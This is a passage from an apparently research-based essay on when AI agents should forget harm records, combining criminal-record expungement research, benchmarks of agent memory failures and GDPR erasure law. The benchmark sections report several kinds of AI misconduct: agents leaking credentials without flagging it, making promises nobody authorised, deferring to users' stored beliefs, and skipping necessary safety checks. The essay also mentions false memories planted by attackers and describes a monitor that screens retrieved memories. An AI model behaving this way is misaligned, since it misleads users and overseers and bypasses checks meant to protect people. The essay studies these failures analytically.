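The main objection to hiding records is that employers who want to avoid people with convictions, and can't find out who has one, may avoid Black applicants instead. Economists call this *statistical discrimination*, judging a person by the average of a group. Agan and colleagues cite an estimate that nearly 25% of Black men in the United States have a felony conviction, compared with 6% of other men. By that estimate, an employer who assumed that Black men had felony convictions would be wrong about three in four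 of them, and would hurt people who have no felony conviction.

*Ban-the-box* laws remove the question about convictions from job application forms, though employers can usually still ask later. For *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination* (2018), Agan and Starr sent about 15,000 invented applications to employers in New Jersey and New York City before and after such laws took effect. At companies that had to remove the question, white applicants got 7% more callbacks than similar Black applicants before the change and 43% more after it.

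Studies of real workers have found mixed results, and *Testing Common Causality of Covariates* (2026) summarises several of them. Doleac and Hansen found that ban-the-box laws reduced employment among young Black men. Craigie found that people with convictions became about 30% more likely to work in the public sector, and Shoag and Veuger found that employment rose by up to 4% in high-crime neighbourhoods. These findings can all be true because Craigie looked only at people with convictions, whereas Doleac and Hansen included the many young Black men who have none, and a law can help the first group at the expense of the second. But Agan and colleagues also cite research by Rose (2021) that found no gains even for people with records. *Ban The Box?* (2022), a theoretical paper, gives one reason to expect little effect: the laws may not have strong effects where applicants have short work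 histories, and people with felony convictions tend to get their first one before they are 25.

Defenders of hiding records can point out that openness doesn't protect Black applicants well either. In Milwaukee, Black testers who reported no convictions got fewer callbacks (14%) than white testers who reported a felony (17%). That gap could be due to chance, but a later New York experiment by Pager and colleagues (2009) also found that Black and Latino applicants with clean records did no better than white applicants just out of prison. Pager acknowledged in 2003 that hiding records might lead employers to guess more about who has one, but thought the benefits might still outweigh the harm.

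Which records disappear also matters. Ban-the-box laws hide last month's conviction along with one from 20 years ago, so an employer learns nothing from a blank form. If only old records disappear, a clean background check still shows that the applicant has no recent conviction, and the employer has much less reason to guess. This is a good argument for letting flags expire after a period without new incidents instead of banning them.

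An AI agent might guess as well. If the broker deletes every person flag but leaves an instruction to "watch for dangerous customers", the assistant has to judge people by whatever is left, perhaps a foreign name, a poor neighbourhood or bad spelling. The broker should remove the instruction too, or tie it to the content of a message. The supplier can check for guessing much as Agan and Starr did, by sending the assistant the same message under different names and comparing the replies.

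### Relief that nobody has to request

Michigan's 6.5% figure is low partly because applying was laborious. Applicants had to follow 11 instructions, be fingerprinted, visit a police station and a courthouse, and pay about $100. Judges appear to have granted about three quarters of recent applications, so most people who missed out had probably never applied, and many didn't know they could.

The process was no easier in Kansas, where applicants had to give the arresting officer's badge number, years after the arrest, and draft an order for the judge to sign if the request failed. Even a successful request did not always clear the record. The court had to notify several agencies, each with its own records, and the researchers found some cases in which the conviction had disappeared but the prison stay was still listed. Anyone reading such a record could tell that a conviction had been removed.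 An AI memory can fail in the same way if the system deletes the original note about Dorn but leaves a summary that describes him as a "known risk".

Automatic sealing avoids most of this. Brookings' *Clean slate laws boost the economy and public safety* counts 13 states, including Michigan, and the District of Columbia that have passed clean-slate laws since 2018. These laws reach people who would never have applied. The evidence so far is that automatic sealing rarely leads to a job when it happens as late as it does now. The long wait may be why, which is a reason to seal records sooner. The Kansas team makes a similar suggestion in Proof Over Precedent's *Will Clearing a Criminal Record Lead to Happiness (and Housing)?* (2026).

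Dorn is worse off than someone with a conviction in Michigan, who at least knows about the conviction. Dorn has probably never heard of the June note. If the broker removes flags only when customers ask, it will remove almost none, and the few who ask will tend to be the most persistent and best informed rather than the safest. The flag should therefore expire automatically unless the manager finds a reason to renew it.

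An automatic end date will not be enough if the note harms Dorn in the first few months. Suppose the broker drops him as a client in July because of it. He may go without insurance for a while, and the next insurer may charge him more because of the gap in his cover. Deleting the note in three years will not lower that premium. The broker can prevent this only by limiting how the note is used from the start. The broker can use it as a reason to refer a question about the receptionist's working days to the manager, but it should not affect whether Dorn can renew his policy, and the broker should not pass it on to the insurer.

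## How old or wrong memories mislead an agent

Suppose the broker takes this advice and tells the assistant to use the June note only when Paul Dorn asks about the staff. The assistant will still see the note when Dorn only wants a copy of his policy. It may follow the instruction, or the note may make its reply a little colder. Attackers can plant false records in an agent's memory, but agents also make mistakes like this with memories that were accurate when they saved them.

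### Counting the errors that memory causes

An agent may make more mistakes over time simply because its work gets harder. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave 1,867 emails from one mailbox at Enron, an American energy company, to an assistant with a memory and to one without. Violations, such as leaking private information or making unauthorised promises, mounted up for both. The emails were becoming more frequent and more sensitive as the company neared collapse, so the rise alone could not show whether memory played a part.

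The researchers therefore kept the test questions fixed and changed only the memory. They fed an assistant the first 200 interactions from a stream of office work, froze its memory, and asked it 40 questions. They repeated this after 400 interactions, 600, and so on. They also asked the same model each question with no memory. They attributed a violation to memory only if the answer with memory was unsafe, the answer without it was safe, and they could trace the unsafe content to something the assistant had retrieved. An automated judge decided which answers were unsafe and agreed with human annotators about 91% of the time.

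Two of the streams were synthetic, one imitating a medical practice and the other a university registrar's office, with about 4,000 interactions each. Of the eight memory designs tested, those that search the whole history for anything similar in meaning got worse as the memory grew, until memory caused a violation on about 30% to 50% of the questions. The rate for a design that favours recent exchanges stayed flat, mostly between 10% and 20%. Rates on the Enron emails were lower but followed the same pattern. Shuffling the stored interactions did not remove the trend, so the amount of stored material seems to matter more than its order.

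The researchers chose questions that had already caused a violation with at least one memory design in a pilot run, so an assistant in a real office would not necessarily get a third or half of its requests wrong. A random sample of ordinary questions showed the same upward trend at lower rates. The trend matters more to the broker than the level, because an assistant that passes a safety test in its first week may fail the same test a year later, even if the model hasn't changed.

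Al-Tawaha and colleagues found a similar trend in agents that run commands on a user's computer. They set up 20 ordinary programming jobs. For each, the agent had earlier saved a note on how to do the work, and following it carelessly would expose a password or other credential. The researchers then added up to 20,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of harmless, unrelated notes to the agent's memory. Agents exposed credentials more often as the memory grew, in all seven combinations of model and platform. GPT-5.4's exposure rate levelled off at 10% on one platform and reached 30% on another, though these rates are rough because there were only 20 jobs. No agent ever pointed out the problem. The researchers suspect that safety instructions lose influence as the surrounding text grows, and that routine notes about configurations make handling credentials seem normal. If so, even harmless old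 notes make an agent less careful with the dangerous ones.

### Records that turn up in the wrong conversation

The researchers found three recurring faults in the office assistants: leakage between contexts, stale information, and summaries that combine facts wrongly. In one case of leakage, an outside creditors' committee asked about a company's portfolio, and the assistant replied with a correct figure from an internal record that it should not have shared with the committee.

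The March note could easily leak in this way. If Hannah Reeve asks what the office has sent her this year, the assistant may find the note and tell her about Hannah Reid's medical report. Reeve may have deleted the original email unread, in which case she would first learn about the report from the assistant.

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 18 models ignore memories that should not affect an answer. Each case gives the model about ten memories about a user and one question. In 200 cases, some memories concern an unrelated part of the user's life, and the median model used them inappropriately in 53% of cases. In another 200, the memories include the user's beliefs or self-image, and the question calls for an objective answer. The median model wrongly deferred to the user in 97% of these. When the researchers replaced the memories in the first group with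 memories from other cases, failure rates fell to between a half and a twelfth of what they had been, so most of these failures depended on what the particular memories said.

The cases are deliberately hard, because a search program generated them and favoured those that most reliably made a set of models fail. A model failed a case if any one of three answers was bad, so a model that fails 53% of cases gives a bad answer between 22% and 53% of the time. The lower figure applies if every case is equally hard, since 1 − 0.78³ is about 0.53, and the higher one applies if the model answers the same cases badly every time. The models differed widely. GPT-5.2 failed only 4% of the cases with irrelevant memories, while one version of Qwen3 failed 91%. But even GPT-5.2 deferred to stored beliefs in 59% of cases, which suggests that deference is harder to fix. These models are about a year old,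 and newer ones may do better.

In the broker's office, irrelevant use would mean that the June threat affects a reply about a change of address. Deference could do more damage. If the memory records that the manager considers Dorn dangerous, and the manager asks how serious Dorn's latest message is, the assistant may just agree with the recorded view. This is an extrapolation, because Pulipaka and colleagues tested what users believe rather than accusations against other people. But the failure would be serious, because the manager would take the assistant's answer as a second opinion.

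An agent can also attach a record to the wrong person. In *Stale, Misattributed, or Late*, Deng and Sinchaisri (2026) tested requests that used only first names, some of which belonged to more than one person. Of 223 ambiguous requests, 145 brought up a fact about the wrong person, usually below the right one. Removing outdated facts does not prevent this, because both facts are current. The office already has two Hannahs, and if it has another customer called Paul, the agent could treat him as someone who threatens receptionists.

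### Records that have gone out of date

An agent can use an old fact even when the correction is in its input. In an example from Al-Tawaha and colleagues, an assistant was asked in an email thread to confirm a postal address. The thread included a corrected ZIP code, but the assistant answered with the old code from its memory.

Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, measured how often outdated information misleads a model, using 74 questions about facts that had changed. For each question, they gave the model four numbered statements, including the latest version of the fact, and told it that higher numbers were newer. When the other three statements were irrelevant, both models they tested answered every question correctly. When the old version of the fact replaced one of the irrelevant statements, accuracy fell to 44.6% for the smaller model, Qwen2.5,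 and to 87.8% for Qwen3-14B. Every wrong answer repeated the old version.

Both models are small, and the test was harsh in one respect, because the new facts were invented while the "old" ones were often true in the real world. For example, the models had to accept that Thomas Kyd wrote *The Marriage of Figaro*. Their training therefore favoured the old answer, but it would not do so for a note about Dorn.

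People rarely number their updates, and often don't announce them. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) contains 400 scenarios in which a later remark makes an earlier one obsolete without contradicting it. For instance, a user who cycles to work later mentions a broken leg. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 55.2% of the questions correctly. In the easier half of the scenarios, it was right 92% of the time when the question asked directly whether the old fact still held, but only 30% of the time when the question assumed it did.

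Suppose the insurer changes its mind in August and pays Dorn's claim. If the manager asks whether Dorn is still in dispute with the office, the assistant will probably find the payment and say no, but if the manager asks for "a firm reply to Dorn, given the dispute", it may well write one. People in a hurry tend to make requests that assume the dispute is still open, and they also most need the correction.

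The threat itself is harder to update than any of these facts. It will always be true that Dorn wrote it in June, even as it becomes less useful as a warning, and no later message replaces it. A memory system that looks for contradictions will never find one, so it will keep the note active indefinitely.

### Summaries that go beyond their sources

In the third fault, the agent combines accurate records into a false one. Al-Tawaha and colleagues describe an assistant that had processed two emails, one granting an employee £15,000 in severance pay and the other granting a colleague £25,000. It summarised them as a range for European staff. When a third employee asked what to expect, the assistant promised £20,000, a figure that appeared in neither email and nobody had authorised.

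A summary can also record a suspicion as a fact. Suppose the receptionist says, "I think it was Dorn who shouted at me on the phone, but the line was bad." A later summary may read "Dorn shouted at the receptionist." *Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) found that two memory products, mem0 and LangMem, made this kind of change in every test of a tentative remark about someone's promotion. A simple store that kept the original words did not make this change.

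Kwon then tested how the change affects an agent's decisions. In an invented office, Alice may only view files, but the agent's memory wrongly describes her as an administrator. The table shows how often five models granted her access she should not have had.

| What the memory contains | Requests wrongly granted |
|---|---|
| A flat statement that Alice is an administrator | 81% for every model |
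| The same statement, attributed to a user | 47–81% |
| "Alice is *probably* an admin" | 0–40% |
| A statement that her role was recorded but never verified | 0–1% |

How confidently a claim was worded affected the models far more than who had supplied it. Recording the receptionist as the source of an accusation may therefore not make the assistant more sceptical, but it is still worthwhile because the manager can go and ask her. Keeping her words "I think" probably would make the assistant more sceptical. Hedged wording doesn't always help, though, since most of the models responded to "reportedly" much as they did to a flat statement.

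Kwon's tests were small and artificial, and a single remembered fact decided each request. When Kwon added an official staff directory that the agent could check, the agent stopped wrongly granting requests. In the office, Dorn's own email serves the same purpose, and the assistant should check it before acting on any summary of it.

### Bad experiences that teach too much

Harm records are often vivid, and a model may give them too much weight. *MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models memories that mixed sound guidance with misleading personal stories. In one pattern, a story about coffee relieving a migraine outweighed medical caution. Other memories made risky behaviour look normal, or mentioned only the times it had worked.

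Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe advice in 27% of cases without memory and 67% with it. When simulated users praised risky answers and complained about careful ones, the rate reached 80% by the third round, compared with 55% without such feedback. Telling the model to be careful lowered the 80% rate to 66%, while giving it web search and a tool for correcting its memories lowered it to 30%. The researchers contaminated these memories on purpose, so the rates are not typical. In tool-use tasks, however, the two models that were also tested without memory failed about as often without it as with it.

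The threat stands out in Dorn's file. If he has been a client for nine years, he has probably sent the office dozens of polite messages, but the assistant saved none of them because none seemed worth remembering. An agent that records only harmful episodes will have a distorted picture of almost everyone in its memory.

Lessons that name no one can also mislead an agent. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) had users tell an agent about a setback caused by uncritical feedback, such as a report that someone had approved without checking. The agent wrote itself a note, and in new sessions the researchers asked it to assess 40 sound arguments. Claude Opus 4.7 found imaginary flaws in about 1% of the arguments without the notes and in 60% with them. With notes, the newer Claude Fable 5 found such flaws in 54%, so the problem has not disappeared as models have improved.

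The researchers also had users tell agents to stop asking for confirmation during trivial coding chores. In later simulated tasks with serious consequences, Claude Sonnet 4.6 skipped a necessary check in 66% to 81% of cases when it had notes from those chores, compared with under 1% when it had none. Of 599 such notes, 93% were broader than what the user had said. Giving the agent the original transcript instead of notes was usually less harmful, but still far worse than giving it neither.

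This is a drawback of reducing episodes to lessons, because details about when a lesson applies are easily lost when the names are removed. "Before sending a medical document, compare the address with the client file" is safe enough, but "Never send anything without double-checking" might delay a form that a hospital needs the same afternoon. A confidence gate would catch the second rule only if colleagues reported the delays as mistakes. The broker should make sure each lesson includes when it applies, and test how the assistant acts on it. Reading the notes is not enough, because Liang and colleagues found that the breadth of a note did not reliably predict how much harm it would do.

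### Whether better retrieval is the cure

Someone who wants to keep everything can reply that these are failures of retrieval. On this view, the June note does no harm in storage, and the assistant needs a better way to decide when to read it. Forgetting would discard useful information to make up for poor search.

There is good evidence that retiring outdated memories helps, even when they stay in the archive. In Deng and Sinchaisri's test, 70.3% of the texts given to the model contained an outdated value when the system did not track updates. When the system retired each old value as a new one arrived, none of the texts did, although the archive still held the old values. Li and Li's archive system showed a similar benefit on two other sets of questions, where leaving replaced facts active lowered accuracy by about 23 percentage points. Chao and colleagues raised GPT-4o-mini's score from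 8.7% to 68% with a system that reviews old memories as new information arrives and marks the obsolete ones.

Forgetting also causes errors. Vinayaka (2026), in *When Should LLM Agents Forget?*, removed facts labelled as out of date before three models answered questions. Accuracy rose by 19 to 23 percentage points when the labels were correct, but fell by about 18 when almost half of them were wrong. Removing a current fact by mistake did more damage than keeping an old one.

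But a search strict enough to keep out the wrong memories also misses the right ones. Pulipaka and colleagues tried giving models only the memories that closely matched the question.

| Average failure rate | All memories supplied | Only close matches supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Using irrelevant memories | 50% | 0% |
| Deferring to stored beliefs | 88% | 14% |
| Failing to make full use of helpful memories | 20% | 97% |

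The strict search prevented most of the harm, but it did so by making the memory nearly useless. Having another model choose the memories was a less drastic compromise. It reduced irrelevant use of memories from 50% to 31% and raised failures to use helpful ones only from 19% to 27%, but deference hardly changed.

An agent may find the right memory and still not use it. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) describes a set of hard tasks in which agents had the correct, current value available 55 times but acted on it only 30 times, and better retrieval barely helped.

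Another option is to check what the system has retrieved before the model answers. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that does this, and it caught 97.0% of real violations on the medical stream and 98.4% on the registrar's. However, its published scores imply that nearly half of its alarms were false on the medical stream and about three in five on the registrar's. The proportion would be higher in everyday use, where violations are rarer. False alarms at this rate are acceptable if an alarm only makes the assistant answer without its memory, but a manager who had to review every alarm would soon start ignoring them.

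For person flags, the reply has a more basic weakness because it assumes that a good search can identify when a record should no longer count. *PACMI* (2026) points out that a stale memory may still be highly relevant to a question. The June note is relevant to every message Dorn sends, so a better search engine will find it more reliably. The office has to decide when the threat should stop affecting how the assistant treats him. That decision depends on how fast the risk falls and how much the flag harms him, which a search engine doesn't measure.

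So the office can keep the record, as the reply suggests, but it should seal the note after a set time instead of relying on a search to filter it by relevance. Sealing also makes it easier to fix Vinayaka's worse error, dropping something that still matters, because the manager can restore the note if Dorn threatens someone again.

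## What privacy and erasure law requires

Paul Dorn may want the June note erased rather than sealed. In most of Europe, he can ask the office what it has stored about him and demand that it erase the note. Hannah Reid can do the same with the March note. The office will sometimes have to comply and sometimes have grounds to refuse, and in a few situations another law will forbid deletion.

The main European law is *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), known as the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The UK kept very similar rules when it left the EU. Both cover any information about an identifiable person, including every person flag. The *controller*, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, is responsible for it. Here the controller is the broker, even if a supplier runs the assistant. The EU is considering changes to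 the GDPR, but governments disagreed about them and postponed a vote planned for June 29, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

### When a person can demand erasure

Under Article 17, a person can have data about them erased "without undue delay" on any of six grounds. These are the most useful ones against a harm record:

- The controller no longer needs the data for the purpose for which it collected them.
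- The person objects to the use, and the controller has no overriding legitimate grounds to continue.
- The controller has used the data unlawfully.

The remaining grounds concern withdrawn consent, a separate legal duty to erase, and data that online services collected from children.

Dorn never consented to the June note, so the broker would probably have to justify it by its "legitimate interests", in this case the safety of its staff. Dorn can object to data use justified this way, and the broker then has to show that its reasons outweigh his. While it decides, Article 18 lets him have the note *restricted*, which means the broker may keep storing it but may use it without his consent only for legal claims, to protect someone else's rights, or for an important public interest.

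The GDPR's closest equivalent to sealing a record is restriction, which it treats as a separate remedy from erasure. The broker therefore can't answer a valid erasure request by sealing the record.

Article 17 also has exceptions, which apply only as far as the controller really needs the data.

| Exception | What it might cover |
|---|---|
| A duty under EU or national law, or an official task | Records of a data leak that a regulator may inspect |
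| Legal claims | Dorn's email, if he or the office may go to court |
| Free expression and information | A newspaper's report of an attack, but hardly a private note |
| Public health | Very little in an insurance office |
| Public-interest archives, research and statistics | A study of how risk falls after a threat, if erasure would seriously impair it |

The words "as far as" limit how the email may be used. The possibility of a lawsuit may justify keeping Dorn's email in a closed file, but it doesn't justify showing the email to the assistant every time he writes.

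Even if nobody asks for erasure, Article 5 forbids a controller from keeping data in identifiable form for longer than its purpose requires. It doesn't specify a number of years, but the EU's Court of Justice set a limit in a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A public register listed people whom a court had released from their remaining debts. The register removed each entry after six months, but SCHUFA kept its copy for three years. The court ruled that a private agency may not keep such an entry for longer than the public register does. The broker has no comparable benchmark because there is no official register of threatening emails.

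Regulators have begun to apply these rules to agents. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), guidance from the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), advises organisations to design an agent's memory so that people can see, correct and erase what it holds about them, and to set strict retention periods. In one example close to the broker's situation, a customer-service agent saves past complaints to handle later ones better, and the AEPD asks whether the memory needs the past customers' personal data at all. The AEPD also warns that activity logs can be a "shadow memory" that may hold the same details after they are gone from the main memory. The advice is general, and the AEPD has not applied it to a record like Dorn's.

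### When the record alleges a crime

Article 10 sets a stricter rule for data about criminal convictions and offences. A private organisation may use such data only under official control, or where EU or national law authorises the use and provides safeguards. Only an official authority may control a comprehensive register of convictions.

Threatening somebody can be a crime, so this rule may apply to the June note even though nobody has charged Dorn. In the UK, the rule also covers allegations. The ICO, the UK's data regulator, says in *What is criminal offence data?* that unproven allegations may be even more likely than convictions to affect people unjustifiably. A UK organisation must meet one of the conditions in the Data Protection Act 2018, such as preventing or detecting unlawful acts.

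EU law is less clear. In 2019 the Court of Justice held in *GC and Others* that information about a criminal investigation or trial falls under Article 10 even if no court established the offence. That case concerned official proceedings, and the Court has not decided whether a company's own suspicion counts when the police have never been involved. National laws also differ on what private organisations may record. The same uncertainty applies to the much larger number of flags that chatbot companies attach to accounts for possible violence.

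Wording may help the broker a little. "Dorn wrote this after the insurer refused his claim" describes a message, while "Dorn made criminal threats" accuses him of an offence. The first version is also more accurate. But a court would consider what the office uses the note for as well as its wording, so Article 10 could still apply.

### How courts have weighed old wrongs

The modern law on old records grew out of *Google Spain* (2014). In 1998 a Spanish newspaper printed notices about the auction of Mario Costeja González's property to recover his social security debts. More than a decade later, a Google search for his name still brought up the notices. The Court of Justice ruled that a search engine must remove such links from the results for a person's name if the information is no longer relevant, even if the newspaper published it lawfully and keeps it online. The person's privacy usually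 outweighs the public's interest in finding the page, but it may not if the person is in public life.

Four years later, in *NT1 & NT2 v Google LLC* (2018), the High Court in London applied that ruling to two businessmen with old criminal convictions. One lost and the other won, for reasons the court gives in its summary.

| | NT1 | NT2 |
|---|---|---|
| Offence | Conspiracy to account falsely | Conspiracy to carry out surveillance |
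| Sentence | Four years in prison | Six months in prison |
| Response to the charge | Contested it and never accepted his guilt | Pleaded guilty |
| Conduct since | Misled the public and the court, showed no remorse | Expressed genuine remorse |
| Present work | Still in business, where his honesty matters | In a field quite different from his old one |
| Result | Google could keep the links | Google had to remove the links |

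Both convictions were *spent*, meaning enough time had passed for English law to treat the men as if no court had convicted them. In each case, the judge considered not only the conviction's age but also whether the information still helped anyone who might deal with the man today. The information about NT1 did, because it reduced the risk that he would mislead people again. The judge found no evidence of any risk that NT2 would repeat his crime, and nobody needed a warning about his current business. NT2 also showed that one newspaper article had exaggerated his crime.

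This approach fits the evidence on recidivism well because it takes into account what a person has done since the offence. It would favour Dorn if he had dealt with the office normally for three years. Remorse is a worse test for an agent's records. Dorn cannot apologise in response to a note he has never heard of, and if he never meant to threaten anyone, it would be honest to say so, whereas NT1 denied his guilt after a trial had established it.

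The judge also thought "right to be forgotten" might be a misleading name. Delisting a page removes it from the results of a search for the person's name, but the page stays on the internet and other searches can still find it. A memory system could work the same way. The June note would no longer come up in a search for "Paul Dorn", but the manager could still find it by searching for "threats against staff". Dorn can ask the broker for more than delisting, though, because the broker holds the original record, while Google only links to other people's pages.

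In *S and Marper v United Kingdom* (2008), the European Court of Human Rights ruled on police records about two people. Police had arrested one at age 11 for attempted robbery, and a court acquitted him. Prosecutors dropped a harassment case against the other after he and his partner got back together. The police kept both people's fingerprints, cell samples and DNA profiles with no time limit. All 17 judges found that this violated the applicants' right to private life, because the policy was blanket and indiscriminate. It made no allowance for a suspect's age, the seriousness of the suspected offence or the lack of a conviction.

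Fergus Gaughran was convicted of drink-driving in Northern Ireland in 2008 after pleading guilty, and got a £50 fine and a 12-month driving ban. The police meant to keep his DNA profile, fingerprints and photograph indefinitely, and he had no real way to have that reviewed. In *Gaughran v United Kingdom* (2020), the government argued that the more data the police keep, the more crime they prevent. The court answered that this argument would justify storing information on the entire population and their dead relatives. It also found a violation in this case.

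*Catt v United Kingdom* (2019) concerned written observations, which are closer to an agent's notes. The police had recorded John Catt's attendance at political protests in a database on "domestic extremism". Catt was a peace campaigner in his eighties with no convictions. The court accepted that the police might have had reason to collect the information at first, but objected that no rule set a maximum period for keeping it.

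These judgments bind governments. A broker, unlike a police force, cannot arrest anyone, and far fewer people see its files. But the court's reply to the government in *Gaughran* applies equally to an operator that keeps every flag because any of them might one day be useful. The court wanted a real chance of review and a storage period that depended on the seriousness of what happened, and a small office can manage both. It did not prescribe a number of years in any of the three cases.

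### Memories that nobody asked for

A person can demand erasure only of a record they know about. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how much ChatGPT had stored about its users and who had decided to store it. They recruited 80 regular users, mostly in Europe and the United States, who used their GDPR right to get a copy of their data and gave them their chat histories. The histories contained 2,050 saved memories.

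Users had asked for only 84 of these, or 4%, and ChatGPT created the rest unprompted. The researchers identified requests by searching for words such as "remember" and "store", so they may have missed some that users phrased differently. But *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) found that 95.36% of 7,051 memory updates were automatic, which is almost the same share. OpenAI tells users that ChatGPT may save useful details without being asked. It also tells them that they control what ChatGPT remembers, but this is true only if they go back and check what it has saved.

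Dash and colleagues then had a language model, GPT-4o, label what the memories contained. It found personal data in 28% of them and data in the GDPR's specially protected categories, such as health, in 7%. About a third of the participants had health information in their ChatGPT memory, although OpenAI's policy is not to save sensitive details unless the user asks. These shares are approximate, because the model agreed with human annotators only 74% of the time on a sample of 100 memories. The GDPR probably covers more than 28% of the memories, because it defines personal data as any information relating to an identifiable person. Even "prefers short answers" is personal data when it is attached to somebody's account.

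The model also found psychological insights in 52% of the memories, including one user's fear of failure when making major career decisions. The category also includes goals, preferences and knowledge, so many of these entries may be no more intimate than a wish to learn Spanish. About 84% of memories were directly based on what the user had written. That rate is good for remembering hobbies, but if one in six accusations went beyond the evidence, many people would have reason to use their right to correct a false record.

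The participants were ChatGPT users, who can read what it has saved on a settings page. Dorn has no account with the broker's assistant, so he can find the June note only by sending the office a formal request for his data. The office normally has to answer within a month, but he has no particular reason to send a request.

### Duties to keep records

By contrast, the EU's AI Act will require an organisation that uses a high-risk AI system to keep the system's automatic logs for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26*. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement as examples of high-risk uses. An amendment in July, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (EUR-Lex, 2026), postponed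 the start of this duty to December 2, 2027 for uses like these, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. The amendment also lets the European Commission's AI Office order the operators it supervises to retain data it needs to check their compliance.

An assistant that sorts a broker's mail is probably not high-risk, but it would be if the broker used it to assess individual customers or set their prices for life or health insurance. If the broker did so and Dorn asked in the second month to have logs that mention him erased, the GDPR and the AI Act would each appear to give the other priority. The GDPR makes an exception for legal duties to keep data, and the AI Act's six-month rule makes an exception for data protection law. No court has resolved this. The broker's safest course would be to keep the logs for six months and remove any names that an inspector would not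 need.

US federal law also requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material to a national clearing house when they learn of it, though not to search for it. Since 2024, services have had to preserve what they report for a year. These duties continue even if the user deletes the chat or closes the account.

A court can also order a company to keep records for a lawsuit that doesn't involve the people in them. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted ChatGPT's output logs as evidence. In January 2025 the magistrate judge refused to order "wholesale preservation" (Wang, 2025, *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig*). But in May she ordered OpenAI to preserve all the output logs that it would otherwise delete. According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), this included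 chats that users had deleted, which the company normally erases within 30 days.

OpenAI objected to the order and lost. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that the district judge thought it reasonable to infer that some users would delete chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright. Most people who delete a chat surely have other reasons, but limiting the order to users who had infringed copyright would have required someone to read the chats first.

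The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended OpenAI's duty to save new logs on September 26, 2025. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already saved, except those of requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. An American who had deleted a chat in June 2025 therefore still could not have it erased, although OpenAI no longer had to keep a German's chat from the same day. OpenAI also had to continue preserving the logs of accounts linked to websites the publishers had named. It restricted access to the saved data to a small legal and security team.

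The exception for Europeans left open whether the GDPR would have allowed OpenAI to keep their deleted chats. Article 17 lets a company keep data when EU or member state law requires it, but an American court order doesn't meet that condition. OpenAI might have argued instead that it needed the logs for a legal claim. No European court or regulator has decided whether that argument would justify keeping millions of deleted chats from people who weren't involved in the dispute.

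The order did not affect business customers with Zero Data Retention, because OpenAI had stored nothing of theirs to preserve. The broker should therefore remove unnecessary details from its harm records early. Once it expects a lawsuit from Dorn or Reid, it may have to keep everything relevant unchanged.

### The American approach

The United States has no general federal right to erasure. Its best-known time limit, the Fair Credit Reporting Act's seven-year rule for charges without a conviction, does not apply to jobs that pay $75,000 a year or more. The act regulates companies that compile reports on people for others. It does not stop a business from keeping records of its own dealings with a customer, so an American broker could keep the June note indefinitely. If several brokers pooled their flags in a shared blacklist, the company running it might well fall under the act.

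Some states go further. Californians, for example, can ask larger businesses to delete personal information the businesses collected from them, with exceptions that include security. Dorn's email would count as collected from him. The receptionist's account of his telephone call is less reliable than the email, but it might not count because it came from her.

American law also gives more weight to free speech than European law does. In *Martin v. Hearst Corporation* (2015), a woman asked newspapers to take down reports of her arrest after Connecticut erased the record. A federal appeals court ruled against her because the reports were still true, even though the state could treat her as if the arrest had never happened. A European court might also have let the newspapers keep their articles, but after *Google Spain* she could have asked Google to remove them from search results for her name.

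### What Dorn and Reid can ask for

If the broker is in the EU, Dorn should first ask for a copy of everything the office and its assistant hold about him. If he finds the words "Dorn is violent", he can have them corrected and have his own account of the message added to the file. He can also have the office restrict its use of a disputed statement while it checks the statement.

He can then object to the June note itself. In the first months the broker has a strong case for refusing, since he wrote the threat, the receptionist still works at the front desk, and nobody knows what he will do. After three years of ordinary dealings, the broker would struggle to show that its reasons still outweigh his, and it should delete the note and every summary that repeats it. It may be able to keep the original email in a closed file for as long as the email could matter to a legal claim. These are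 predictions based on the text of the law and on cases about other kinds of record. No court or regulator has decided how long a company may keep a warning about a customer in an agent's memory.

The law is also unsettled on how much an agent may do with such a note on its own. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to decisions made solely by automated means if these have legal or similarly significant effects. If the assistant refused to renew Dorn's insurance because of the note, and no person reviewed the refusal, Article 22 would very likely apply. It probably would not apply to a curt reply, and if the assistant passed his message to the manager, a person would make the decision. But small disadvantages can add up, and no court has considered a case in which an agent was slightly less helpful to someone over a period of years.

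Reid's claim against the assistant's copy of the March note is stronger than Dorn's against his. She did nothing wrong, and the assistant doesn't need her name to check addresses. The note may also count as health data, which has extra protection. In *Lindqvist* (2003), the Court of Justice held that a reference to a colleague's foot injury and her half-time work for medical reasons was health data. If Reid asks, the broker should remove her name from everything the assistant can search. Hannah Reeve, who only received the email, can reasonably ask for the same.

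Reid probably cannot have the whole episode erased. Article 33 of the GDPR requires controllers to document every personal data breach, including what happened, its effects and what they did about it, so that a regulator can check. The article does not require the victim's name or set a period for keeping the record. But the office may need to know whose report it sent, in case Reid claims compensation or Reeve turns out to have forwarded it. Reid might want the record kept for the same reason. If the broker no longer needs it but she needs it for her claim, Article 18 lets her ask the office to keep it but restrict its use.

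The agent can keep the lesson about checking addresses even if it deletes Reid's name, provided that nobody can tell from the lesson whom it concerns, because the GDPR does not apply to anonymous information. The rule about the bakery owner's psychiatric report would not be anonymous. No court has yet said when a rule that an agent derived from someone's record stops being that person's data.

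## Whether an agent can delete what it has learned

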